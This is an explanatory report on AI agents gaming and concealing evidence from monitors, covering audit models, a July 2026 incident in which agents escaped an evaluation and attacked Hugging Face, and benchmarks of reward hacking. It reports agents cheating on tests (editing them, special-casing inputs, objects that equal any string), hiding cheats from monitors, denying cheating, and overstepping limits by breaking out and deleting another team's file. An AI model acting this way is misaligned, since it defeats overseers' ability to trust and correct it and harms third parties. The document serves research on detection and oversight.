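| Leaves it | 0 | All | 9 − qF | More than 3 |
| Burns off some | 1 | A quarter | 8 − qF/4 | More than 8 |
| Burns off all | 2 | None | 7 | No amount is enough |

If the controller can burn off all the soot for 2, it earns 7 by doing so, however large the fine F is and however often the inspector comes. If erasing the soot cost more than 3, the controller would earn less than 6 that way and would have no reason to do it. Gans and Holden prove more generally that when an agent can erase the evidence for less than it gains from the violation, no sanction and no audit rate will deter every type of agent. In economics, a "type" is one possible version of the agent, with its own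 gains and costs. The overseer can't tell in advance which type it faces.

When a controller can hide part of the evidence, more inspections can lead to fewer catches. Suppose the controller can't burn off all the soot, and the fine is 10. If the inspector comes on 10 per cent of days, the controller earns 8 by leaving the soot and 7.75 by burning off some, so it leaves the soot and the inspector catches it on 10 per cent of days. If inspections double to 20 per cent of days, leaving the soot earns 7 and burning off some earns 7.5, so the controller burns off some and the inspector catches it on only 5 per cent of days. The amount of smoke hasn't changed, but an overseer who judged compliance by the number of catches would think the problem was going away.

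Gans and Holden show that this can happen in general. Stronger auditing deters some agents, but those that still violate conceal more, so the chance of catching them can fall. They can also do more harm to others, because concealment may itself be harmful. In the furnace, for instance, the hot cycles burn extra fuel.

### Three conditions for rare audits

According to Gans and Holden, rare random audits make authorized behavior the best choice for every type of agent under three conditions. Evidence of the violation must survive concealment, the agent must have no way to learn before it acts whether an audit is coming, and the overseer must be able to impose a sanction larger than the loss of the task's reward.

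The furnace table shows what happens when evidence fails to survive. To see why the timing of the audit must stay secret, suppose the controller can find out each morning, at a cost of m, whether the inspector is coming. It then burns cleanly on inspection days and runs the fan on the others, which earns on average

6q + 9(1 − q) − m = 9 − 3q − m.

This is more than 6 whenever q is less than 1 − m/3. If finding out costs 0.3, the overseer has to inspect on at least 90 per cent of days to remove any gain from it. The size of the fine doesn't affect this condition, because the controller never pays it. Gans and Holden conclude that rare but severe audits are the most exposed to this kind of reconnaissance. The overseer can remove the problem by drawing lots after the day's burning is over, provided the soot is still there to inspect.

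Rare audits also fail to deter steering when the sanction is capped. If the controller can lose at most the day's reward, steering earns 9(1 − q) on average, and the inspector has to come on more than a third of days to make 6 the better choice. The cap matters far more when the agent has no honest way to earn anything. On a day when the only fuel is wet and can't burn cleanly, the controller can shut down and earn 0, or run the fan and earn 9(1 − q). Running the fan is better unless detection is certain. Similarly, in Hochberg's model of unsolvable tasks, only near-certain detection deters concealment if cheating and concealment reduce the agent's payoff only slightly.

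Both papers propose rewarding the agent for stopping. If the overseer gives the controller 5 for shutting down on a wet-fuel day, an inspection rate of one half is enough, because running the fan then earns it only 4.5. But if the overseer can't tell wet fuel from dry and gives more than 6, the controller will shut down on days when it could have burned cleanly. Agarwal and colleagues saw a version of this problem when they trained only the solver, which ended up declining to answer almost everything.

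Gans and Holden list credit for stopping as one remedy for erasable evidence. The overseer can also obtain better evidence, or make concealment harder by leaving the agent fewer ways to do it. Each of these changes a number in the table that a larger fine does not change.

They also consider an overseer who scores the agent by a randomly chosen method and trains it to dislike uncertain scores. Suppose steering scores 9 when the program uses the sensor and 2 when it uses the soot, while the cleaner burn scores 6 by either method. A controller that dislikes risk enough will choose the certain 6, even if the program rarely uses the soot. But if the controller can raise its soot score above 6, after subtracting the loss from the hot cycles, steering beats the cleaner burn under both methods, so no amount of risk aversion changes its choice. A more risk-averse agent may also conceal more if it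 keeps violating.

### The July 2026 incident

Gans and Holden apply their conditions to an incident in July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a test environment. The test, ExploitGym, required each agent to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and bring back a string of text, the flag, as proof. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that were meant to work alone and offline gained internet access and began sharing discoveries on an improvised message board. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated separately and estimate in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly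 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Most of the agents had already obtained their flags by cheating. They kept going because the published description of the test led them to expect a second check, in which a scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify any agent that had not used the specified weakness. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. OpenAI writes that the agents attacked another company's systems "for no improvement on evaluation score".

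An agent that reasons about its grader thus responds to the constraint it expects, which the overseer may never have built. To predict its behavior, an analyst has to use the agent's own estimates of the sanction and the chance of detection in the comparison. METR found that the attack seemed to be motivated more by learning how the scorer worked than by finding legitimate solutions. Gans and Holden's model predicts this reconnaissance when an overseer fixes the grader in advance.

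Their main diagnosis concerns the sanction, which the agents expected to be disqualification. Disqualification could take away at most the credit for the task, and many of the agents could not earn that credit honestly. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models before the incident, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. METR adds that some tasks were impossible because of unintended faults in the test. Like the furnace controller with wet fuel, these agents earned nothing by stopping, so an unauthorized attempt could not leave them worse off.

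Agents that believed the scorer would already disqualify them had even less to lose. METR describes agents that recruited others for experiments likely to ruin the recruits' own tasks. In one message, the recruiter argued that the recipient's score was already lost. For an agent in this state, Gans and Holden propose a further penalty for continuing, which works only if the agent would have to give something up to continue without leaving evidence.

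Gans and Holden say that evidence of the main violation survived the attempts to alter it that investigators observed. METR's findings support this, with some reservations. About 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined contained false entries, which appeared to be small tests, and it saw no sign that any agent had removed earlier evidence by July 13, when the period it studied ended. But the investigators relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable, they lacked a small part of the record, and they could not rule out more skillful alterations. OpenAI's timeline also shows that agents gained deeper access to the company's systems after July 13. The evidence probably survived, but an overseer planning for more capable agents shouldn't count on the same outcome.

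A larger sanction would have had to come during training, since an evaluation only measures what a model has already learned. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model involved and found that attempts to find hidden files, inspect system settings and probe the limits of tools had increased during the run. Training then reinforced this behavior. The company has since expanded its use of graders that assess how a model completed a task. These graders reward a model for recognizing a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. In the terms of Gans and Holden's model, this reward lowers the net gain from violating.

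### Whether better monitoring can keep up

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, starts from the same incident and a similar comparison but is much less hopeful about deterrence. Baum considers a training program that rewards an agent for accomplishing a mission and penalizes it when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. If violating the rules still yields more expected reward after penalties, training can favor agents that treat safety rules as obstacles to get around. Baum would prefer an agent that treats a rule as evidence of what the people who wrote it want.

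The two papers agree that an agent violates when its gain exceeds the expected penalty, and that the prospect of detection can teach it to avoid detection. Baum accepts that improving the monitor can help, but maintains that it leads to a cat-and-mouse game that humanity may be unable to risk losing even once if AI systems become capable enough to cause major harm.

The papers differ over whether the numbers in the comparison can change. Suppose the fine for the furnace is 40 and the controller's chance of a fine is 10 per cent. The expected fine is 4, so complying is better. If further training makes the controller better at avoiding detection and halves that chance, the expected fine drops to 2, and running the fan is better again. Baum argues that more training can reduce safety in this way. Gans and Holden let an agent choose how much to conceal, but practice doesn't improve its methods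 or lower their cost.

*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) defines φ(r) as the lowest chance of detection at which any available strategy earns a reward of at least r. The paper assumes that φ rises strictly, and at a non-decreasing rate, so more reward always means a higher chance of detection. Under that assumption, a large enough penalty for detection leaves the agent worse off if it seeks any reward above the honest level. If the agent can easily erase the evidence, φ stays at zero beyond the honest level and no penalty works. Baum worries that training keeps pushing φ down.

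A scalable fine can work as Gans and Holden say if the overseer can secure some record that the agent can't alter or avoid, however skilled it becomes. If all the evidence comes from monitors that the agent can learn to evade, Baum's prediction is more plausible, and money spent on raising the fine is wasted.

The papers also differ in what they assume the agent knows. Gans and Holden assume an agent that understands the audit rules and perceives the odds correctly, so a fine can deter it even if it has never paid one. A simple learner must be fined before the fine can deter it. If the overseer audits one violation in a thousand and the controller runs the fan 300 times during training, there is a 74 per cent chance that it never pays a fine. In that case, training has reinforced running the fan 300 times, exactly as if there were no inspector. Gans and Holden warn that a nominal sanction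 need not change how an AI agent ranks its actions. An overseer can audit much more often during training than afterwards, but that helps only if the agent can't tell whether it is still in training.

Baum raises this last problem for alignment training in general, which is extra training intended to teach a model to respect safety rules. Suppose that 30 per cent of the furnace controller's training days are safety lessons on which the inspector always comes, that the inspector comes on 10 per cent of the other days, and that the fine is 10. A controller that can't distinguish the two kinds of day faces a 37 per cent chance of inspection and an expected fine of 3.7, so it complies. A controller that can distinguish them complies during the lessons but runs the fan on ordinary days, when the expected fine is only 1. Baum compares this to a language model that explains safety rules well when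 asked about them but fails to apply them during a task.

### Motivated reasoning, and behavior that payoffs don't explain

Baum also argues that training can favor motivated reasoning, in which a model reasons toward a conclusion that suits it, even when the reasoning itself is never scored. If a model writes that a rule doesn't apply and then breaks the rule for a higher reward, training makes both the argument and the violation more likely.

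Experiments have found this pattern. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) gave models a written constitution, rewarded behavior that conflicted with it, and had a second model score how genuine the reasoning looked, from 1 to 5. Motivated reasoning increased during training on every task. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested models that had first been through character training, which teaches a model to hold to a set of rules as part of its personality. When training then rewarded them for answering harmful requests, these models argued more often than gpt-oss-20b, the comparison model, that their rules didn't apply. After training that rewarded cheating on coding tasks, monitors caught fewer of their cheats than of gpt-oss-20b's. Outside the rewarded behavior, the effects of character training wore off only partly. These experiments rewarded misbehavior directly, which is a harsher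 test than ordinary training with an imperfect monitor.

Other results don't fit a pure comparison of payoffs. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave coding agents a task in which one of the tests contradicted the written specification. Five of seven models cheated to pass the test, in 88 per cent of episodes overall. When the researchers added one sentence saying which instruction took priority, none of the models cheated in 280 episodes, and in 279 the agent left the test failing and reported the conflict. The sentence added no fine or inspection. It may have changed what the agents thought counted as success, but the result also shows that some cheating comes from unclear instructions, and clarifying those takes much less effort than monitoring. OpenAI found a similar effect after the July incident. The model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than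 a hundredfold in ExploitGym runs that used ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software.

Researchers also disagree about whether training makes models care about reward itself. Apollo Research and OpenAI developed a test that uses invented documents to teach a model what its grader likes and what another authority likes, then measures which of the two the model tries to please. They applied it to versions of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning. In the LessWrong post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce their result with the open model Olmo 3 and found no such effect.

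Agarwal and colleagues say an agent has an incentive toward a behavior only when the training signal makes that behavior more likely. We can compare what an agent gains and loses by changing the reading without knowing whether it has an incentive in this sense.

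## How to recognise the behaviour in documented cases

An investigator can find out whether an agent has steered a reading in three steps:

1. Compare the reading with an independent check, which is a measure of the real outcome that takes no part in training and that the agent cannot affect.
2. Vary the agent's access to the reading while keeping the task the same.
3. See whether access improves the reading without improving the outcome.

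In the furnace example with a penalty equal to the sensor reading, a controller with a working fan does best at high fuel with the fan on, where the sensor reads 2 and the chimney emits 8 units of smoke. If engineers disconnect the fan and retrain the controller, it does best at low fuel, where the sensor reads 2 and the chimney emits 2 units. The overseer sees the same reading both times, but a soot filter at the top of the chimney, out of the controller's reach, would collect four times as much soot in the first case.

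A mismatch between the filter and the sensor isn't enough to implicate the controller, because a broken sensor would produce one too. To tell which is responsible, the engineers can disconnect the fan while the controller burns the same fuel. If the reading jumps from 2 to 8, the fan was holding it down, but if it stays at 2, the sensor is faulty.

### A gripper, a vacuum cleaner and a boat

Christiano and colleagues reported an early case in 2017, from experiments in which people judged short videos of an agent's behavior and the agent learned from their judgments. A simulated gripper was supposed to grasp an object. Instead it placed itself between the camera and the object, so it appeared on screen to be grasping it. The monitored feature was the evaluators' judgment of the video, the intended outcome was a grasp, and moving into the line of sight was easier than grasping. A second camera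 at the side would have provided an independent check. Moving the first camera would have tested whether the gripper's position created the appearance of a grasp, because a real grasp still looks like one from another angle. An agent in one of *MONA*'s gridworlds blocks a camera in a similar way.

The story of the backward-driving vacuum cleaner has much weaker support, since it is an anecdote in a list of specification-gaming examples kept by the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna. Someone penalized a robot vacuum for hitting things with its bumper, and it learned to drive backwards because it had no rear bumper. The monitored feature was the bumper's contact signal, the real outcome was avoiding collisions, and reversing was easier than steering around the furniture. Every reading was correct, as with the furnace's second chimney. A video of the room would have shown the collisions,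 and adding a rear bumper would have shown whether the robot drove more carefully when rear collisions were penalized too. The anecdote illustrates the mechanism well, but it doesn't show how often such things happen.

The problem in OpenAI's boat race was a badly chosen criterion. The case resembles this behaviour because the boat's score rose although it never finished the course. But a perfect count of the targets hit would have given the same score, and the agent had no influence over the counting for an investigator to remove.

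DeepMind (2020) treats the points for hitting targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward, extra reward along the way that makes an objective easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which behavior is best unless they are "potential-based", meaning that the designer gives every position a value and rewards the agent for the change in value as it moves. Ignoring any discount for later rewards, a boat that circles back to its starting point would earn no net shaping reward under such a scheme, because the gains and losses cancel, whereas CoastRunners gave points for the same three targets on every lap.

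A better sensor would have stopped the gripper but not the boat. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have kept the boat from going around in circles, and that seems right. But about six months later, the gripper exploited human feedback. An evaluator watching a screen is also a sensor, and an agent can learn to exploit the limits of what the evaluator can see.

### Software tests as sensors

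Few overseers read all the code that a coding agent writes. They run tests, which are short programs that call the code and compare its answers with expected values, and they take a pass as evidence that the code meets the specification. Overseers want working code but monitor the test results, and it is easier for an agent to satisfy the tests alone than to write code that works.

An independent check is harder to find here than with the furnace. *EvilGenie* found that extra tests the agent never sees improved detection only minimally. A language model that judged the agents' work was highly effective in unambiguous cases.

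*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids the need for a judge by making honest success impossible. It takes programming tasks from two established benchmarks and alters the tests to contradict the written specification. One task is to write a function that counts certain integers in a range. For one input the correct count is 2, but the altered test requires 3. Code that follows the specification fails this test, so any agent that passes must have violated the specification.

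Some tasks had a single wrong expected value like this one, which Zhong and colleagues call the "one-off" version. In the "conflicting" version, they kept the original test and added a copy with a different expected answer, so no consistent function could pass both. A language model wrote the alterations. For the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in large software projects, the researchers ran each altered test against the known correct fix and against the unfixed code, and threw out any test that either one passed. That left 349 tasks. Another 103 came from LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming problems.

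The agents could read and edit the test files and submit up to ten times, with feedback on each failure. In the main experiments, they had strict instructions not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification.

GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50 per cent of the conflicting tasks and o3 on 49 per cent. Agents cheated far less on the self-contained problems, where GPT-5's rate was only 2.9 per cent on the one-off version. Agents also cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easier. Zhong and colleagues point out that an agent may need to understand the codebase even to take a shortcut. Shortcuts are therefore also easier to take on easier tasks.

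The agents cheated in four ways. Some edited the tests, changing the criterion. Some wrote code that recognized a test's inputs and returned the expected answer. Others counted how many times a test had called a function and changed the answer on a later call. The fourth method is most like the furnace fan. One conflicting task required an error code to equal two different strings, and GPT-5 wrapped the code in an object that counts as equal to any string, so both comparisons succeeded. The test ran as written, but its result no longer depended on the value it was checking.

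On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79 per cent of their cheats. GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four cheating methods more than 14 per cent of the time. An overseer who looked only for edited test files would therefore catch most of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder but miss much of the cheating by GPT-5 and o3.

Zhong and colleagues also varied the agents' access to the tests, as the second step of the diagnosis requires. When they hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero. When they let agents read the tests but not change them, the result was in between. Opus 4.1 lost its main method, but special-casing and the altered comparisons still worked. Hiding the tests also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks, because tests help honest programmers too. That loss would be hard to separate from a drop in cheating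 on ordinary tasks, but the impossible tasks avoid the problem because no agent can pass them honestly.

An agent that can't see the tests also can't see that they conflict with the specification, so the experiment shows that cheating depends on access to the tests, but not why an agent with access cheats. The wording of the instructions had a large effect. Replacing a loose prompt with a strict one reduced GPT-5's cheating on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks from 92 per cent to 1 per cent, and o3's from over 85 per cent to 33 per cent. The loose prompts asked for code that followed the specification and told the agents not to modify the tests, but didn't say what to do if the two disagreed. Much of the cheating under those prompts may have been a guess about which took priority.

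On the SWE-bench tasks, clearer wording helped much less. GPT-5 cheated on 66 per cent of the conflicting tasks with a looser prompt and 54 per cent with the strict one. An option to ask for human intervention worked better. When the agents could submit a short phrase that requested it and ended the task at once, GPT-5's rate dropped to 9 per cent and o3's to 12 per cent. Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

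### Rates in late 2026

The models in those experiments are now more than a year old. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, published on the technology site TechRadar on 6 December 2026, Cawley (2026) wrote that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This claim probably comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company had launched five days earlier. For each of 20 models, the tracker gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The figures below for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

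| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Astra's 0.8 per cent and GPT-5's 76 per cent aren't comparable, so they don't show that cheating has almost vanished. Gray Swan gives agents ordinary tasks, while the tasks in *ImpossibleBench* can't be passed honestly. The two also count different things. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free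 up space in a shared store of software builds, and it deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. That was bad conduct, but the space really was free afterwards, and an independent measurement of the disk would have matched the reading. Gray Swan's rates therefore include both steering and other kinds of misbehaviour, and the totals don't show how much of each.

There is some evidence that Claude Fable 5.2 behaves better when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put the model in an environment with a tempting shortcut, which it took in 34 per cent of runs. Adding one line that said the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior reduced this to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 per cent to 53. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice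 calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a model that recognizes a benchmark of cheating can lower its score there without cheating less anywhere else.

peralice's group has a benchmark of its own, on which Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30. Gray Swan gives both models the same 4.1. So a rate belongs to a model and a set of tasks together, and it can move a long way when the tasks change. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which gives agents multi-step tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, found rates from zero to 13.9 per cent across 13 models. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, unprompted reward hacking occurred in 30.5 per cent of runs on open-ended research tasks and 2.9 per cent on narrow ones, though the two sets of tasks differ in more than the agent's control over the evidence.

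An agent's earlier experience also affects how often it cheats. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, with no teammate's work to copy, 33 per cent cheated. Later, on a new problem with an empty shared record, the rate was 70 per cent among agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat and 32 per cent among those that had seen an empty record. An evaluator who tests each agent alone, with no earlier experience, would measure a rate close to the lower figure.

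The clearest recent comparison of a monitored score with an independent check comes from cybersecurity. In a capture-the-flag exercise, such as the test behind the July 2026 incident, the overseer checks whether the model has submitted a hidden string of text, which is meant to show that it broke into the system. Finding a published solution online is often easier than breaking in. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a study in which the security firm Dreadnode ran 22 models on 23 tasks under three different prompts and audited each of the 1,518 records. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5 per cent of tasks on average but solved only 26.1 per cent without cheating. Some models passed up to five times as many tasks as they solved without cheating.

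### Separating a broken rule from an unclear one

An investigator can use the three steps to establish that a reading is worthless and still explain it wrongly. For example, a small experiment from November 2026 (Hoang, *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*) repeated an earlier test in which OpenAI's Astra model plays one game against a strong chess program. The prompt said that the game would measure "your ability" to play chess, and only a win scored. Astra used the chess engine Stockfish in all 20 attempts. It won 19 games and drew one, and never mentioned the engine in its final answer.

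The monitored feature was the result of the game, the real outcome was the model's own chess strength, and the easier route was to let the engine play. Astra may not have knowingly broken the rule, because "your ability" could reasonably include the tools at hand, especially for a model trained to use tools. Hoang linked the phrase to a short file that defined it as what the model could work out through its own knowledge, understanding and reasoning, without mentioning engines. In all five games, Astra read the definition first, didn't use the engine, and lost.

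A smaller change worked nearly as well. When "your own reasoning" replaced "your ability", Astra used the engine in one game out of ten. Hoang found the effective wordings by trying 41 variants three times each, then running the best five in ten fresh games to reduce the chance of picking one that had done well by luck.

Five games is a very small sample. A model that used the engine 45 per cent of the time would still go five games without it about once in twenty tries. But the drop from 20 out of 20 is too large to attribute to chance, and an ambiguous instruction explains it better than a willingness to break a known rule. Astra's silence about the engine is harder to interpret. It looks like concealment, but a model that considered the engine fair might not have thought to mention it.

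Brendan Long, commenting on Hoang's post, objects that people who use an AI system need to know beforehand that it will do what they mean, and can't try dozens of phrasings to see which one works. This is a fair point about safety, but it doesn't show that the original diagnosis was correct. A system that misinterprets a vague instruction may be dangerous, though it needs a different remedy from one that breaks a rule it has understood.

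Running the task again with the rule stated plainly helps to distinguish cheating caused by unclear instructions from cheating with another cause. When Dreadnode told its models to solve each challenge legitimately and not to search the internet for the answer, they kept cheating. Its harshest prompt, which listed the forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0 per cent to 8.5 per cent. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating under that prompt, and for four models a stricter prompt increased the cheating. The methods also shifted from searching the web toward probing the test's own infrastructure. Unclear wording may account for some of the original 33 per cent, but it does not explain the remaining cheating well.

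### NIST's definition and its advice on transcripts

An evaluator who only wants to know whether a score is valid can ignore what the agent understood. In late 2025 guidance for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Hamin and Edelman define evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the evaluator has implemented it, in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement". On a companion page, NIST adds that the evaluator's intent is what counts, whether or not the model understood it or should have. By this definition, Astra's 20 games with the engine were cheating, even if Astra misread the instruction.

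Hamin and Edelman distinguish two kinds of cheating. In solution contamination, the model finds information that reveals the answer, such as a published walkthrough or a later version of the code that contains the fix. In grader gaming, it exploits a gap in the automated scoring. On one of the center's cybersecurity benchmarks, agents had to exploit a specific known vulnerability. Some instead crashed the server with a generic denial-of-service attack, and the scoring program counted the crash as success. This happened in at least 4.8 per cent of the logs.

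An evaluator can test for contamination by removing the suspected source. NIST describes how Scale AI caught models using their search tools to look up benchmark answers. When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks, performance fell by about 15 per cent. Some of that drop could reflect the loss of legitimate reference material, so it is best to confirm the cause in the transcripts, which record each agent's actions step by step.

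Hamin and Edelman recommend reviewing transcripts for cheating, with AI tools to help people cover more than they could read alone. They also advise evaluators to close loopholes in tasks and state clear rules in prompts, and they want each benchmark to have standard expectations about what agents may use. If one laboratory lets agents search the web and another doesn't, their scores on the same benchmark aren't comparable.

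Reviewers need the transcripts because the agents' own accounts are unreliable. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked.

Automated review also misses a lot of cheating. NIST presents its rates as lower bounds, and its review found successful cheating in only 0.3 per cent of logs from Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks. In Dreadnode's audit, which used newer models and the ordinary prompt, the gap between passes and honest solutions was 15.4 per cent of runs. Zhong and colleagues tested language models as monitors on transcripts known to contain cheating. The monitors caught 86 to 89 per cent of the cheats on the self-contained problems but only 42 to 65 per cent on the SWE-bench tasks. In one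 case that a monitor missed, the task was to stop a database program from using outdated option names. The agent wrote code that still preferred an outdated name, as the altered test required, and the monitor accepted its justification of "backward compatibility".

Finding the exact command an agent used to cheat is harder still. Meta's HackBench contains 169 records of AI research agents' work, 41 with cheating that arose naturally and 128 with cheating that the researchers inserted. 杨 (2026) reports in *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* that the records typically exceed a million characters and average 264 commands, of which usually only one is a cheat. The best model tested, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed cheats and false alarms.

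Some evaluators plan for detection when they write the task. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in coding tasks, each built so that a program can detect when an agent has used it. Reviewers then don't have to notice one bad command among hundreds, but the method detects only the shortcuts that someone thought to plant.

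## How to make the readings harder to change

An overseer can improve the evidence behind the penalty without changing the agent's objective. The aim is to make the agent lose more by steering the readings than by complying. In the furnace example with three settings, the controller gives up 4 by burning cleanly, so it complies only if every way of steering would make it give up more than 4. The overseer can penalize the ways of steering that engineers know about, add sensors, or build a program that detects tampering.

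### A penalty for covering dirt

Osei used a simulated cleaning robot to test a penalty on known exploits. The robot operates on a 5 × 5 grid in which four cells hold dirt and one holds a disposal bin. At each step it can move in one of four directions, vacuum, or cover dirt with a rug. Vacuuming picks up dirt, or empties the robot's load if the robot is on the bin. The robot can carry only one unit of dirt at a time.

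A simple sensor counts the cells that look clean, excluding the bin. Its count starts at 20 (25 cells minus 4 dirty ones and the bin) and can reach 24. The true score counts only deliveries to the bin. Covering a unit of dirt or picking it up raises the sensor's count by 1, and carrying it to the bin doesn't raise the count further.

Osei first compared two hand-written programs on 20 random layouts. One covered all the dirt it reached. It scored 24.0 on the sensor and delivered none to the bin. The other took dirt to the bin, and it scored 23.9 and delivered 3.6 units on average. An overseer who saw only the sensor's count could hardly tell the two programs apart.

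Osei then trained a neural network to control the robot, rewarding it for increases in the sensor's count. A small shaping reward encouraged it to move toward the nearest dirt, or toward the bin when it was carrying something. After 500 episodes of 40 steps each, the robot finished with a count of 23, but it had covered two cells and delivered nothing.

The fix subtracts 2 from the training reward each time the robot covers dirt, and another 2 if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. Covering a cell therefore gains 1 and loses 2. After 800 episodes, the robot again finished with a count of 23, but this time it covered nothing and delivered two units.

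### The identity and its bound

Osei proves that the cost measures the gap between the sensor and the truth exactly. Over any episode,

proxy = true + cost,

where proxy is the total rise in the sensor's count, true is the number of deliveries and cost is the total of the two costs above. The proof considers what can happen to each unit of dirt.

| What happens to the unit | Added to proxy | Added to true | Added to cost |
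|---|---|---|---|
| The robot covers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot delivers it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The robot picks it up and never delivers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In every row the first number is the sum of the other two, so the same is true of the totals. At most one unit can end up in the last row, because the robot carries one at a time. Osei leaves out dirt that the robot never touches, but this doesn't affect the proof because that dirt would add zero to all three totals.

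A bound follows at once. If training never lets the cost exceed some number K, then

true ≥ proxy − K

in every episode, and not just on average. Osei didn't train a robot under such a cap. The bound would rule out a high sensor score with little cleaning behind it, but a robot that never moved would also satisfy it, with zeros throughout. A cap of zero would also be awkward to enforce. A program can block the cover action, but it can't undo a pickup that the robot no longer has time to deliver.

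Osei checks the identity against both trained robots, but the published figures don't quite fit. The penalized robot's count rose from 20 to 23, which matches two deliveries and a cost of 1. Since it covered nothing, that cost must come from a unit it was still carrying at the end, although Osei describes its final policy as free of abandonment. For the unpenalized robot, Osei reports a total rise of 2, equal to its two covers, but also a final count of 23, which is a rise of 3. Either the final count should be 22, or this robot was also carrying a unit at the end and its cost should be 3. The identity would hold in either case, so the error is in the reporting, not the proof.

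Osei blames the missing deliveries on poor navigation, with the robot moving back and forth near the edge of the grid. Discounting also weakens the penalty. Training weights each step's reward at 95 per cent of the one before, and the robot's input includes no clock. A robot that picks up dirt and never delivers it gains 1 immediately and loses 2 only when the episode ends, so if the end is 14 or more steps away, the discounted loss is less than 1. Leaving the shaping reward aside, the robot therefore gains by picking up dirt early even if it never delivers it, though it would gain more by delivering it.

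### What the designer had to know

The identity is exact because Osei built the exploits into the grid and wrote a cost for each. If the robot could also sweep dirt through a doorway and off the grid, the sensor's count would rise by 1 with no delivery and no cost. The identity would then fail, and a robot trained with the same penalty would have reason to use the doorway.

The penalty also depends on information that the sensor doesn't provide. The training program directly records whether the robot covers dirt and whether it is carrying any at the end. Anyone with those records can rearrange the identity to get true = proxy − cost and calculate the number of deliveries. Osei emphasizes that the robot learns without receiving the true score, as it would have to in practice, but with a penalty multiplier of 1 instead of 2, the training reward would equal that score, apart from shaping. The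 experiment shows what an overseer can do with a complete and reliable record of the agent's relevant acts, but not how to manage without one.

In the furnace example, the equivalent is a log of the fan motor's activity that the controller can't alter. Engineers could use it to penalize long runs of the fan while allowing the two-second bursts that clean the lens. If they have such a log, this is an easy and sensible remedy for the fan, but the log doesn't cover the second chimney.

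The penalty also didn't produce the deliveries by itself. Osei gave the robot 20 recorded episodes of honest cleaning, which supplied half of every training batch. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote these demonstrations in the robot's memory, and its deliveries fell back toward the unpenalized level. Osei doesn't report a run with demonstrations and no penalty, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Osei also trained and tested the robot on a single layout.

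### When more sensors help

If engineers can't list every exploit, they can make the reading depend on more instruments. Suppose the overseer installs five smoke sensors and counts a violation when any of them reads too high. If the controller needs a separate fan for each sensor, and each fan lowers its payoff by 1, then steering all five lowers its payoff by 5. Burning cleanly lowers it by 4, so the controller does better to comply. But if one fan can blow air across all five sensors, steering them still lowers the payoff by only 1, and the extra sensors give the controller no more reason to comply.

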